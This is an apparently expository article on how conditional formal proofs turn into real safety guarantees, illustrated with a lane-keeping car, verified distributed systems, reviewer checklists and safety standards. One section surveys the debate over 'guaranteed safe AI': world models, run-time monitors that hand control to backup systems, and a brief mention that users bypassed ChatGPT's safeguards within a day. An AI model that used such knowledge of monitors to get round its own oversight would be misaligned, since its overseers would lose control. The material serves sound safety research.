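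The other bugs were serious. Nine of the 11 in the linking code made servers crash or hang. In Chapar, the algorithms assume a reliable network, but the servers exchanged updates over UDP, which can lose or duplicate packets. A duplicate could overwrite new data with old, so a client might read a reply and then fail to find the request it answered. The developers responded, correctly, that consistency holds if the network behaves as their model requires, but that guarantee does not protect a client when the network duplicates a packet.

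Verified code could also fail in ways its proof didn't cover. Verdi's proof didn't account for memory, and if a server fell more than 500,000 requests behind, a function generated from verified code exhausted the leading server's stack memory and crashed it.

Chapar's faulty check was vacuous. It was supposed to confirm that anyone who could see the announcement of a new photo could also see the photo. Instead, it confirmed that the announcement wasn't empty, in a branch that ran only when the announcement read "Uploaded". The other specification bug, in IronFleet, was an omission. The researchers changed seven lines to switch off IronFleet's protection against executing a request twice, and the program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers didn't consider this a bug, because they had never meant the specification to cover repeated requests.

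For comparison, Fonseca and colleagues sampled a year of bug reports from four unverified systems in practical use. Of the 555 bugs, 12 were in the protocols, and every system had at least one of these. They attribute the difference from verified systems to redundancy, since a verified component can violate its specification only if its code contains a bug and a second bug, in the specification or the verifier, hides the first.

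The comparison is suggestive but rough, because the unverified systems have more features and far more users to report problems. The researchers warn against comparing the totals. In *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, a thread on a system-safety mailing list, Jones (2017) objected that the fair comparison is with other techniques given the same resources. The study can't show whether eight months of proof achieve more than the same time spent testing.

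It does support the defenders' claim about where failures come from. The bugs clustered in interface code, typically a few hundred lines long, and a test kit aimed at that code detects 13 of the 16. It also supports the critics, since a user of these systems could still have lost data. The defenders' result may not carry over to perception, because it is possible to list the ways a network can mishandle a packet but not all the images a road can produce.

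### Turning the proof into a probability

A conditional proof yields a number when someone can measure how often its assumption fails. The proof shows that every journey on which the assumption holds is safe. Every harmful journey is therefore one on which the assumption failed, so

P(harm) ≤ P(the assumption fails).

Suppose the steering team uses the lane proof with ε = 0.7, and the camera misses this bound on 1 frame in 100,000. At ten frames per second, an hour's drive has 36,000 frames. The chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances, a rule called the union bound. The chance of a miss during the hour, and so of leaving the lane, is therefore at most

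36,000 × 0.00001 = 0.36.

The limit of 36% holds whether or not the misses are independent. The chance of at least one miss would be about 30% if they were independent, and about 3% if they came in bursts of 12, because the same number of misses would then fall on far fewer journeys.

The miss rate only has to describe frames that the car sees while it is in its lane, since under the proof it can't leave before the first miss. The other assumptions need failure rates too. If the wind exceeds its limit on 2% of journeys, the limit on the probability of harm rises to 0.38. If nobody knows how often the equation of motion is wrong, the proof gives no such limit.

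The car may leave its lane on far fewer than 36% of journeys, because the assumption is sufficient for safety but not necessary. A car in the middle of the lane can tolerate an error of 1.6 m. An error that violates the assumption is harmful only if it is large enough, in the wrong direction and at a bad moment.

No regulator would accept an upper limit of 0.36. For the limit to fall to one in a million per hour, the camera could miss the bound on only 1 frame in 36 billion. Demonstrating this directly, with 95% confidence, would take about 3 million hour-long test drives without a miss. The same number of drives without a lane departure would demonstrate the car's safety with no proof, which strongly supports the critics' case.

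The proof can still save work in two ways. After changing the controller, the team can reuse its camera measurements if they cover the positions the new controller visits, whereas it would have to repeat a test of the whole car. The team can also prove safety under a weaker assumption that fails less often. In the earlier example with occasional errors of 0.8 m, assuming that three bad frames never come in a row would be enough.

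### Guarantees that weaken gradually

Under the ordinary contract, a single error of 0.71 m removes the guarantee for the rest of the journey. The lane car's motion allows a better one. Each step halves the old offset and adds at most 0.5E + 0.1, where E is the largest camera error so far. Because 1 + ½ + ¼ + … never exceeds 2, the offset after k steps satisfies

|xₖ| ≤ 0.5ᵏ|x₀| + E + 0.2.

The effect of the starting position x₀ fades, and each extra centimetre of camera error adds at most one centimetre to the long-run limit. Control theorists call a system with this kind of guarantee input-to-state stable. An error of 0.71 m now raises the limit from 0.90 to 0.91 m instead of removing it.

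The formula still overestimates the effect of isolated errors because it assumes the largest error occurs at every step. For linear systems, Dean and colleagues write the state as a weighted sum of all past disturbances and perception errors. In the lane example, an error has a weight of 0.5 at the next step, then 0.25, then 0.125. Suppose the car is in the middle of the lane when the camera makes one error of −1.5 m, more than twice the assumed bound, and the wind adds to its effect. The car moves to 0.85 m. If the next frames are accurate, it returns to 0.525 m and then to about 0.36 m, even though the wind keeps pushing it away from the middle.

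A guarantee that weakens gradually can still be too weak. A single error of −5 m would move the same car 2.5 m sideways, and the formula correctly allows for this. The error must also stay limited as the car moves, so Dean and colleagues restrict the controller's gain.

Discrete controllers need a different measure, because a request is either served or missed. Suppose a controller shares a printer between two users. Its contract assumes that they never send requests at the same step, and guarantees that it serves every request immediately. Once both users send requests at the same step, the assumption is false for the whole run, so a controller that then shuts down forever still meets the contract. A more robust controller would serve one request, drop the other and keep serving later requests.

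Bloem and colleagues proposed in 2009 that synthesis tools should look for the second kind of controller by minimising the ratio of system failures to environment failures. The robust printer controller drops one request for each double request, so its ratio is 1, while the one that shuts down has no finite ratio. In a later paper on handling assumptions in synthesis, Bloem and other colleagues set four goals for a controller. It should:

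- meet its guarantees when the assumptions hold,
- do as well as it can when they fail,
- keep trying even if some environments could defeat it, and
- help its environment to satisfy the assumptions.

They argued that every existing approach failed to meet at least one criterion. The robot that blocked its neighbour in the maze meets only the first.

### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

The same disagreement has arisen about advanced AI systems, where the assumption is a model of the world the system acts in. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) argue that above some level of risk, developers should have to provide a quantitative safety guarantee. A world model would describe the effects of the AI's actions, a safety specification would state which effects are acceptable, and a verifier would show that the AI meets the specification relative to the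 model. They argue against relying on tests alone, citing ChatGPT, whose safeguards users bypassed within a day of its release even though OpenAI had evaluated it for months.

They acknowledge that a world model's assumptions "may hold only part of the time" and want the guarantee to allow for this. For example, if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, they conclude that a policy proved safe for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With the lane camera's miss rate and 36,000 steps, this bound is about 70%, while the union bound is 64%. The 70% bound is correct if, at every step, the chance of an error given no earlier errors is at most ε. An average error rate of ε isn't enough, because if no journey had more than one miss, 36% of journeys would have one.

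Dalrymple and colleagues also propose monitoring the assumptions during operation. Their self-driving car has a full specification for the scenarios in its world model and a smaller one for everything else. When a monitor detects that the car has left the modelled scenarios, it hands control to a backup system whose proof relies on weaker assumptions. In the lane example, a light sensor could trigger the backup when the sun is low.

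In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson (2024) replied that proofs apply to symbols, not to the physical world. For example, engineers verified the onboard software for the Perseverance rover's landing on Mars but had no proof that the rover would land. By Dickson's figures, about half of all Mars missions have failed, and software accounts for about 20% of the risk, so perfect software would still leave about 80% of it.

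Much of the argument concerns machines that make DNA, which Dalrymple and colleagues suggest could be built so that they provably can't produce certain pathogens. Dickson argues that predicting precisely whether a new virus is harmful would require simulating it in a human body over years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. Even with such a proof, a buyer couldn't easily confirm that their machine is the one the proof describes. Dickson concludes that strong guarantees against the most serious AI threats are unlikely in the near term, although verification can still make code more reliable.

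Nora Ammann, a co-author of the proposal, argues in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) that a useful model must be sound but need not be exact. A model that only gives 50 degrees as an upper limit on a future temperature can be right without predicting the temperature. Similarly, a virus that can't enter human cells can't infect anyone, so checking each of its proteins against those on the cell's surface would be enough. Ammann accepts that this rule would also block some helpful gene therapies.

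In a comment on Ammann's post, Steve Omohundro, another co-author, described a narrower goal. A biosafety board would list the permitted sequences, and the proof would show only that the machine makes nothing else. Proving this is far easier than proving a sequence harmless, but someone still has to establish that everything on the list is safe.

The two sides also disagree about what the proposal promises. Dickson thinks most of its advocates believe in guaranteed failure rates of 0%. Martinez Suñe, commenting on Dickson's post, pointed out that the specification can allow some probability of harm, and Ammann denies promising "100% safety". For Ammann, a proof that the chance of overheating is at most 1% would count as a guarantee. One commenter who works on the approach suggested that "guaranteed" is a misnomer if the method is just one imperfect layer of protection among several. The name,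 like the mathematics, could create the false confidence that critics worry about.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds had criticised the approach in a talk, *Formal Verification is Overrated*, saying that the biology it needs is about a thousand years away. A commenter on Ammann's post, apparently Hatfield-Dodds again, rejects as "risible" the claim that sound approximations can be non-vacuous. The objection matters because a model that permits every possible event is sound, but nobody can prove anything useful from it. Perception contracts face the same conflict between conformance and correctness. Ammann's virus rule is a plausible sketch of a model that is both sound and useful, but it isn't a working example, and the commenter asks for a demonstration instead of more papers.

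The same comment calls run-time monitoring an excellent idea, but pointless for anybody who believes they have a guarantee. That objection would be fair if the guarantee were unconditional. But if the guarantee depends on an assumption, the proof identifies what to monitor, and the monitor detects when the proof no longer applies.

Dickson also expects any guarantee to cover only short periods. Ammann answers that short periods can be enough if a simpler backup controller is available. Before each action by the advanced AI, a checker would confirm that the backup could still bring the system to safety afterwards. If the checker couldn't confirm this, it would hand control to the backup. The proof then has to cover only the next step or two, but it depends on the backup and on the model used to predict the next step.

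Ammann limits the approach to fields with a solid scientific basis, such as electrical grids and supply chains, and doesn't consider it promising for chatbots. The objection in the critical comment is that advocates cite such narrow fields when discussing feasibility, but the dangers of general AI when discussing importance. Ammann answers that securing critical infrastructure would reduce the damage a hostile AI or person could do, even if the AI itself came with no guarantee.

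Research funding has since moved towards software and hardware. The British research agency ARIA runs the Safeguarded AI programme, which Dalrymple led and Ammann now directs. In November 2025, ARIA (2025) said it had dropped a planned phase of machine-learning research because frontier models had advanced faster than expected and Dalrymple thought it more likely than not that no team would have won the funding. The revised plan, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, supports open-source tools that fleets of AI agents could use to produce formally verified products. In 2026, ARIA expected that the first applications would probably be in cybersecurity and microelectronics.

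The critics have fewer objections to this work. Dickson recommends verifying the code of powerful AI systems, and Hatfield-Dodds broadly favours using AI to produce verified software, though not as a substitute for AI safety research.

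## What should a reviewer check?

Reviewers can only check the assumptions they know about, and many published proofs leave out the ones about perception. Li and colleagues surveyed 104 papers and found 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees. They looked for the word "assume" and for phrases such as "under", "given", "subject to" and "provided that". For each assumption, they recorded which guarantee depended on it and what the paper said would happen if the assumption failed, then tagged it by subject.

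| Subject of the assumption | Share of tags |
|---|---|
| Modelling, such as how the equations simplify the vehicle | 53.8% |
| External constraints, such as other road users or the accuracy of a simulator | 19.0% |
| Physical conditions, such as starting positions and timing | 18.7% |
| Sensing and perception | 8.5% |

Safety was the most common kind of guarantee, but perception assumptions made up a smaller share of the assumptions behind safety claims than behind claims about performance or feasibility (whether a workable plan exists). Li and colleagues conclude that authors often leave the connection between perception and safety implicit. They also describe a paper that states its sensing assumption precisely, as a limit on how many measurements can go missing in any run of a given length. A reviewer could test that assumption against a sensor's log.

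They recommend four changes to how researchers report guarantees:

- Say whether the guarantee depends on the starting state. If it does, give the shape and size of the set of permitted starting states, and show how the result changes with its size.
- State what the proof requires of sensors and perception, such as limits on noise, delay and missed detections. Show how the result changes when these limits are tighter or looser.
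- Give measurable properties of any neural network, such as how fast its output can change with its input.
- Report the uncertainty from limited data separately from the uncertainty in each run.

They express the last recommendation as a formula with two probabilities:

Pr over data [ Pr over runs [guarantee holds] ≥ 1 − α ] ≥ 1 − δ

The claim is that the guarantee holds on at least a fraction 1 − α of runs. If engineers repeated the data collection many times and made the claim each time, it would be correct in at least a fraction 1 − δ of the repetitions.

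The survey probably understates how often researchers think about perception. Li and colleagues assigned the tags by hand, and only a 10–20% sample was coded by two people. They warn that their broad "abstraction" tag may include some perception assumptions, and that authors may omit assumptions to save space. Their search terms also favoured papers on modelling and verification. The 8.5% doesn't measure how often industrial safety proofs omit perception assumptions, but it is a good reason for reviewers to ask for them.

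### A nine-step review

| Question | Ask for | A failure means | A pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. What does the proof assume, and who has to show that it is true? | A list of assumptions, each with an owner and evidence | The proof relies on something nobody is checking | Whether the list is complete and the evidence sound |
| 2. Can the assumptions hold while the guarantee is put to work? | A witness trace in which the car has to steer to stay in its lane | The proof may be vacuous | Whether the model lacks other ordinary behaviours |
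| 3. Are the assumptions consistent with the dynamics? | A search for behaviours that engineers know can happen | The assumptions conflict or exclude normal driving | Conflicts in behaviours nobody searched for |
| 4. Could some component meet each contract? | A realizability result that uses the component's real inputs | The proof may describe a system nobody can build | Whether the fitted component meets its contract |
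| 5. Does the proof rely on each component? | A new run of the proof with each component's guarantee removed | The proof is no evidence about that component | Whether the proof relies on enough of the guarantee |
| 6. Does the proof fail for an unsafe system? | New runs with components known to be unsafe | The model, an assumption, the property or the tool is wrong | Faults nobody tried |
| 7. How large an error can the system tolerate? | The largest bound that works, and a counterexample just above it | If no bound works, better perception can't rescue the proof | Whether perception is that accurate |
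| 8. Does the fitted component stay within the bound? | Errors on operational data that nobody used in the design | The proof doesn't apply in the conditions where the bound fails | Rare conditions and later changes |
| 9. How much of the intended use does the proof cover? | The share of journeys on which every assumption holds | The proof says too little about normal use | What happens on the other journeys |

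The order matters because an early contradiction makes later results meaningless. Steps 2 to 7 also rely mainly on the model and a computer, whereas measuring the camera's errors can take months of driving.

For the first step, the reviewer can search the documents for the phrases that Li and colleagues used and record the same details about each assumption. The list should include assumptions about the tools behind the proof. Of the survey's tags, 10% concerned fixed tools and prior information, such as simulators and risk maps. If the simulator is wrong, the guarantee may fail even if the equation of motion is accurate. Assumptions that one team makes about another team's component also deserve close attention. Gacek and colleagues took up compositional proofs partly because most problems in commercial aircraft software occur when engineers put components together, while errors within single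 components are relatively rare.

In the realizability step, the camera's input should be the image, not the car's true offset. Otherwise the check will pass for any error bound. If the tool runs out of time, the contract hasn't passed, but the reviewer can ask how many steps the tool completed. Gacek and colleagues' tool reports this number, which may give some confidence in the contract.

The counterexample in the seventh step shows that the limit comes from the system, not the tool. If a tool proves the lane car safe with an error bound of 0.5 m but fails at 0.6 m without finding a counterexample, the car may still be safe at 0.6 m. At 0.71 m, a constant error and a steady wind can push the car over the line, so no tool could prove it safe with that bound.

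### Removing guarantees and inserting faults

Engineers remove a component's guarantee by letting the component produce any output its interface allows. In the lane example, the steering could move the car any distance at every step. They then run the proof again, and if it fails, it relied on the steering's guarantee.

If the proof still succeeds without one of its assumptions, this shows only that the assumption was unnecessary, not that the proof is defective. A proof with fewer assumptions applies to more situations and leaves less to discharge. For example, if the lane proof works without the earlier speed limit of 30 m/s, and speed really makes no difference to lane keeping, the team can delete the limit and nobody has to show that the car obeys it.

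A proof shouldn't be cited as evidence about a component it doesn't rely on. Peper and colleagues proved that a car already close to its goal will reach it, but this would still be true if the car's network reported random positions. Reviewers also need to take care with backup components. If either of a car's two cameras is enough to keep it in its lane, the reviewer has to remove both cameras' guarantees at once to see whether the proof relies on them.

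Removing a guarantee is a crude test because it allows absurd behaviour. A proof might rely only on the steering never throwing the car half a metre sideways. That proof would fail with unrestricted steering, as it should, but would still succeed with steering that does nothing.

Inserting a known fault tests for this. The engineers replace a component with one that makes the system unsafe and run the proof again, and this time it has to fail. For the lane car, they could try:

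- steering that someone has disconnected
- the earlier controller that corrects by 2.5 times the reported offset
- a camera that always reports 0, which has the same effect as disconnected steering

The engineers should first produce a trace on which the altered car leaves its lane. Without one, they can't tell whether a successful proof is a mistake or the altered car really is safe.

A reviewer who replaces a component to test a proof must also remove the original component's contract from the model. Suppose the reviewer inserts a camera with a constant error of 5 m but leaves in the assumption that |e| ≤ 0.7. No behaviour satisfies both, so the proof succeeds vacuously and shows only that the camera breaks its contract. If the 5 m error replaces the assumption, the proof fails.

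The reviewer can use the same faulty camera, which always reports 0, to check the measurements that are supposed to show that the error bound holds. Its error is as large as the car's offset from the centre, so it would pass even the strict bound of 0.1 m if the engineers measured it only within 0.1 m of the centre. They would detect the fault if they tested the camera across the whole lane.

Inserted faults can also expose problems outside the model. Running IronFleet's build tool on a deliberately faulty program would have revealed the tool's flaw whenever the prover crashed. Fonseca and colleagues used an inserted fault to show that IronFleet's specification doesn't cover repeated requests. Even if the developers intended the gap, the reviewer learns what the proof leaves out.

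### Two proofs about the same car

The following comparison uses the lane car from the earlier rounding example, with invented measurements. In ordinary light, the network's raw estimate is accurate to 0.1 m, but the camera's software rounds it to the nearest multiple of 0.5 m, which raises the largest error to 0.35 m. In low sun, the raw estimate is wrong by 0.8 m even before rounding.

Two teams each prove that the car never gets more than 0.9 m from the centre. Both assume that the wind moves the car by at most 0.1 m per step.

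The 0.1 m proof assumes that the camera's error is at most 0.1 m, that its reports are multiples of 0.5 m, and that the car starts at the centre.

The 0.7 m proof assumes that the camera's error is at most 0.7 m while the car is in its lane, and counts rounding as part of the error. The car may start anywhere within 0.9 m of the centre. The proof applies only when the sun isn't low and the lane markings are visible. A monitor is supposed to hand control to the driver in other conditions.

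| Step | 0.1 m proof | 0.7 m proof |
|---|---|---|
| 1. List of assumptions | Nobody owns the rounding assumption, which came from an interface document | Every assumption has an owner |
| 2. Witness trace | Every trace has the camera reporting 0 and the car never steering | Camera error and wind push the car towards the line, and the steering keeps it inside |
| 3. Consistency with the dynamics | The wind can't push a car at the centre 0.1 m to the left twice in a row | The wind can do this |
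| 4. Realizability | No permitted report is accurate enough at an offset of 0.25 m | Engineers found no identical images from offsets more than 1.4 m apart |
| 5. Guarantees removed | Fails without the steering's guarantee or the camera's error bound, as it should | Fails without either, as it should |
| 6. Faults inserted | Succeeds with disconnected steering and with steering that overcorrects | Fails with both, as it should |
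| 7. Largest tolerable error | 0.7 m, once the team drops the rounding assumption | 0.7 m |
| 8. Measured error | Up to 0.35 m in ordinary light, so the assumed bound is false | Up to 0.35 m in the permitted conditions |
| 9. Share of journeys covered | Almost none | At least 90% |

The 0.1 m proof passes the fifth step because unrestricted steering can move the car from 0 to 0.5 m and then to 1 m. The camera can report each of these positions exactly, so the assumptions hold while the car leaves its lane. With the steering disconnected, the car can't make such jumps, so it could leave the lane only by drifting through positions like 0.25 m, where the assumptions fail. The proof excludes those paths, so its conclusion is that the car is safe.

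The team can repair this proof by deleting the rounding assumption and raising the error bound to 0.35 m. The proof then fails for both kinds of faulty steering, as it should, and applies to the real camera in ordinary light.

The 0.7 m proof is meaningful, but the reviewer should still check whether the camera stays within 0.7 m often enough. Suppose it did so on all 3,000 journeys in the test data, and those journeys are a random sample of journeys in the permitted conditions. The team can say with 95% confidence that the bound holds on at least 99.9% of such journeys. In the formula recommended by Li and colleagues, δ is 0.05 and α is 0.001. One journey in 1,000 could still violate the bound, which is far too many if every violation causes an accident. But the measured errors are only half as large as the proof allows, and some violations would not cause an accident.

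The 90% in the last row is calculated from how often the other conditions fail. Suppose the sun is low on 2% of intended journeys, something hides the lane markings on 6%, and the wind exceeds its limit on 2%. At most 10% of journeys then fall outside the proof. The reviewer needs to know how quickly the monitor detects low sun and whether the driver can take over in time. Nobody has explained what happens in strong wind, which the monitor doesn't measure.

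These measurements may not apply if the manufacturer sells the car in another country. Peper and colleagues calculate the probability that a perception model still fits a new environment. They chose this over an ordinary test for a significant difference between the two environments. With little data from the new country, such a test could easily miss a real difference, and a reader might mistake that for evidence that the model still applies. A reviewer can ask for three numbers from their method: the confidence that the model describes the original environment, the probability of safety it predicts, and the confidence that it fits the new one.

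### What do safety standards ask for?

Standards focus mostly on listing assumptions and showing that they are true. ISO 26262, the main safety standard for electronics in cars, has guidance for suppliers who develop a component before they know which vehicle will use it, known as a "safety element out of context". The supplier makes assumptions about what the vehicle will require and provide, and the carmaker must confirm them when it fits the component.

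The supplier passes its assumptions on in a safety manual. The *Best Practice Guideline* from ZVEI, a German industry association, says the manual describes the constraints on using the component and the work needed to integrate it. *Exploring Safety Elements out of Context* (2026), an introduction by the testing company Intertek, lists timing constraints, communication protocols and environmental limits among the typical assumptions. The manual covers much of the first step of the review, but it could state both the 0.1 m error bound and the rounding rule without anyone noticing that they conflict.

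Part 10 of the standard gives guidance on these components. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2012), the first edition of that part, describes itself as informative only, so it explains the standard without adding requirements. It also limits ISO 26262 to hazards caused by malfunctions and excludes a system's normal performance. If a camera network works as designed but misjudges the car's position in low sun, the error may therefore fall outside the standard. A companion standard, ISO 21448, covers such hazards.

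Aviation has more specific guidance on proofs in DO-333, the formal methods supplement to DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software. *Guidance for Using Formal Methods in a Certification Context*, by Brown, Delseny and colleagues, described the draft in 2010, a year before DO-333 was published, so the final wording may differ. The draft asked engineers to describe and justify every assumption in a formal analysis, including those about the computer and the range of the data, and to verify their assumptions about the software system. They also had to deal with any logical inconsistency in the formal statements before further analysis.

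The draft also required a sound method of analysis, which never reports a property as true when it may be false. Soundness doesn't prevent vacuous proofs, because a sound method can correctly prove anything from contradictory assumptions.

Two other provisions resemble steps in the review. Engineers could show that each detailed requirement has a purpose by proving that it is necessary to satisfy some higher-level requirement. This is close to removing a component's guarantee to see whether the proof fails. They also had to show that the requirements specify an output for every input. That doesn't establish realizability, since the students' microwave contract specified two incompatible values for the remaining cooking time on the same input.

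In *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) at the University of York give a method for building a machine-learning safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is safe. Their method includes much of what the eighth and ninth steps require. Engineers must test the network on data its developers haven't seen and show that the tests cover the relevant kinds of variation and their combinations. The test team should also examine cases at the boundaries of safe operation and conditions known to cause trouble.

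Hawkins and colleagues also warn against bounds that mean little to the people deploying a system. Engineers learn little about a network's behaviour in rain from a proof that it tolerates pixel changes of up to 0.06, so Hawkins and colleagues want results stated in terms such as steering angles. They also require engineers to monitor the key assumptions during operation and to reduce the risk when one fails. In their example, a car whose pedestrian detector works only in daylight measures the light and returns control to the driver when it gets too dark.

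However, AMLAS doesn't resolve the main difficulty with formal proofs. It requires engineers to show that the formal model is valid and that all assumptions about the system and its surroundings hold. Its safety case template includes a claim to this effect, but Hawkins and colleagues say the guidance doesn't develop the claim further. A team therefore knows that it has to justify its perception error bound, but has no template for the argument.

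AMLAS covers only the machine-learning component, and Hawkins and colleagues tell engineers to use it alongside other standards. One of these is UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, which requires a safety case for the whole product.

Neither the DO-333 draft nor the verification stage of AMLAS requires a witness trace, a realizability check, a proof run with a known unsafe component, or the largest error that the controller can tolerate. The 0.1 m proof shows why this evidence can matter. Its assumptions are consistent, because a car that stays at the centre of the lane forever satisfies them. A team could justify the error bound by measuring the network's raw estimates, and the rounding assumption by reading the camera's software. Each justification would look sound on its own, yet the team could certify a car with disconnected steering.
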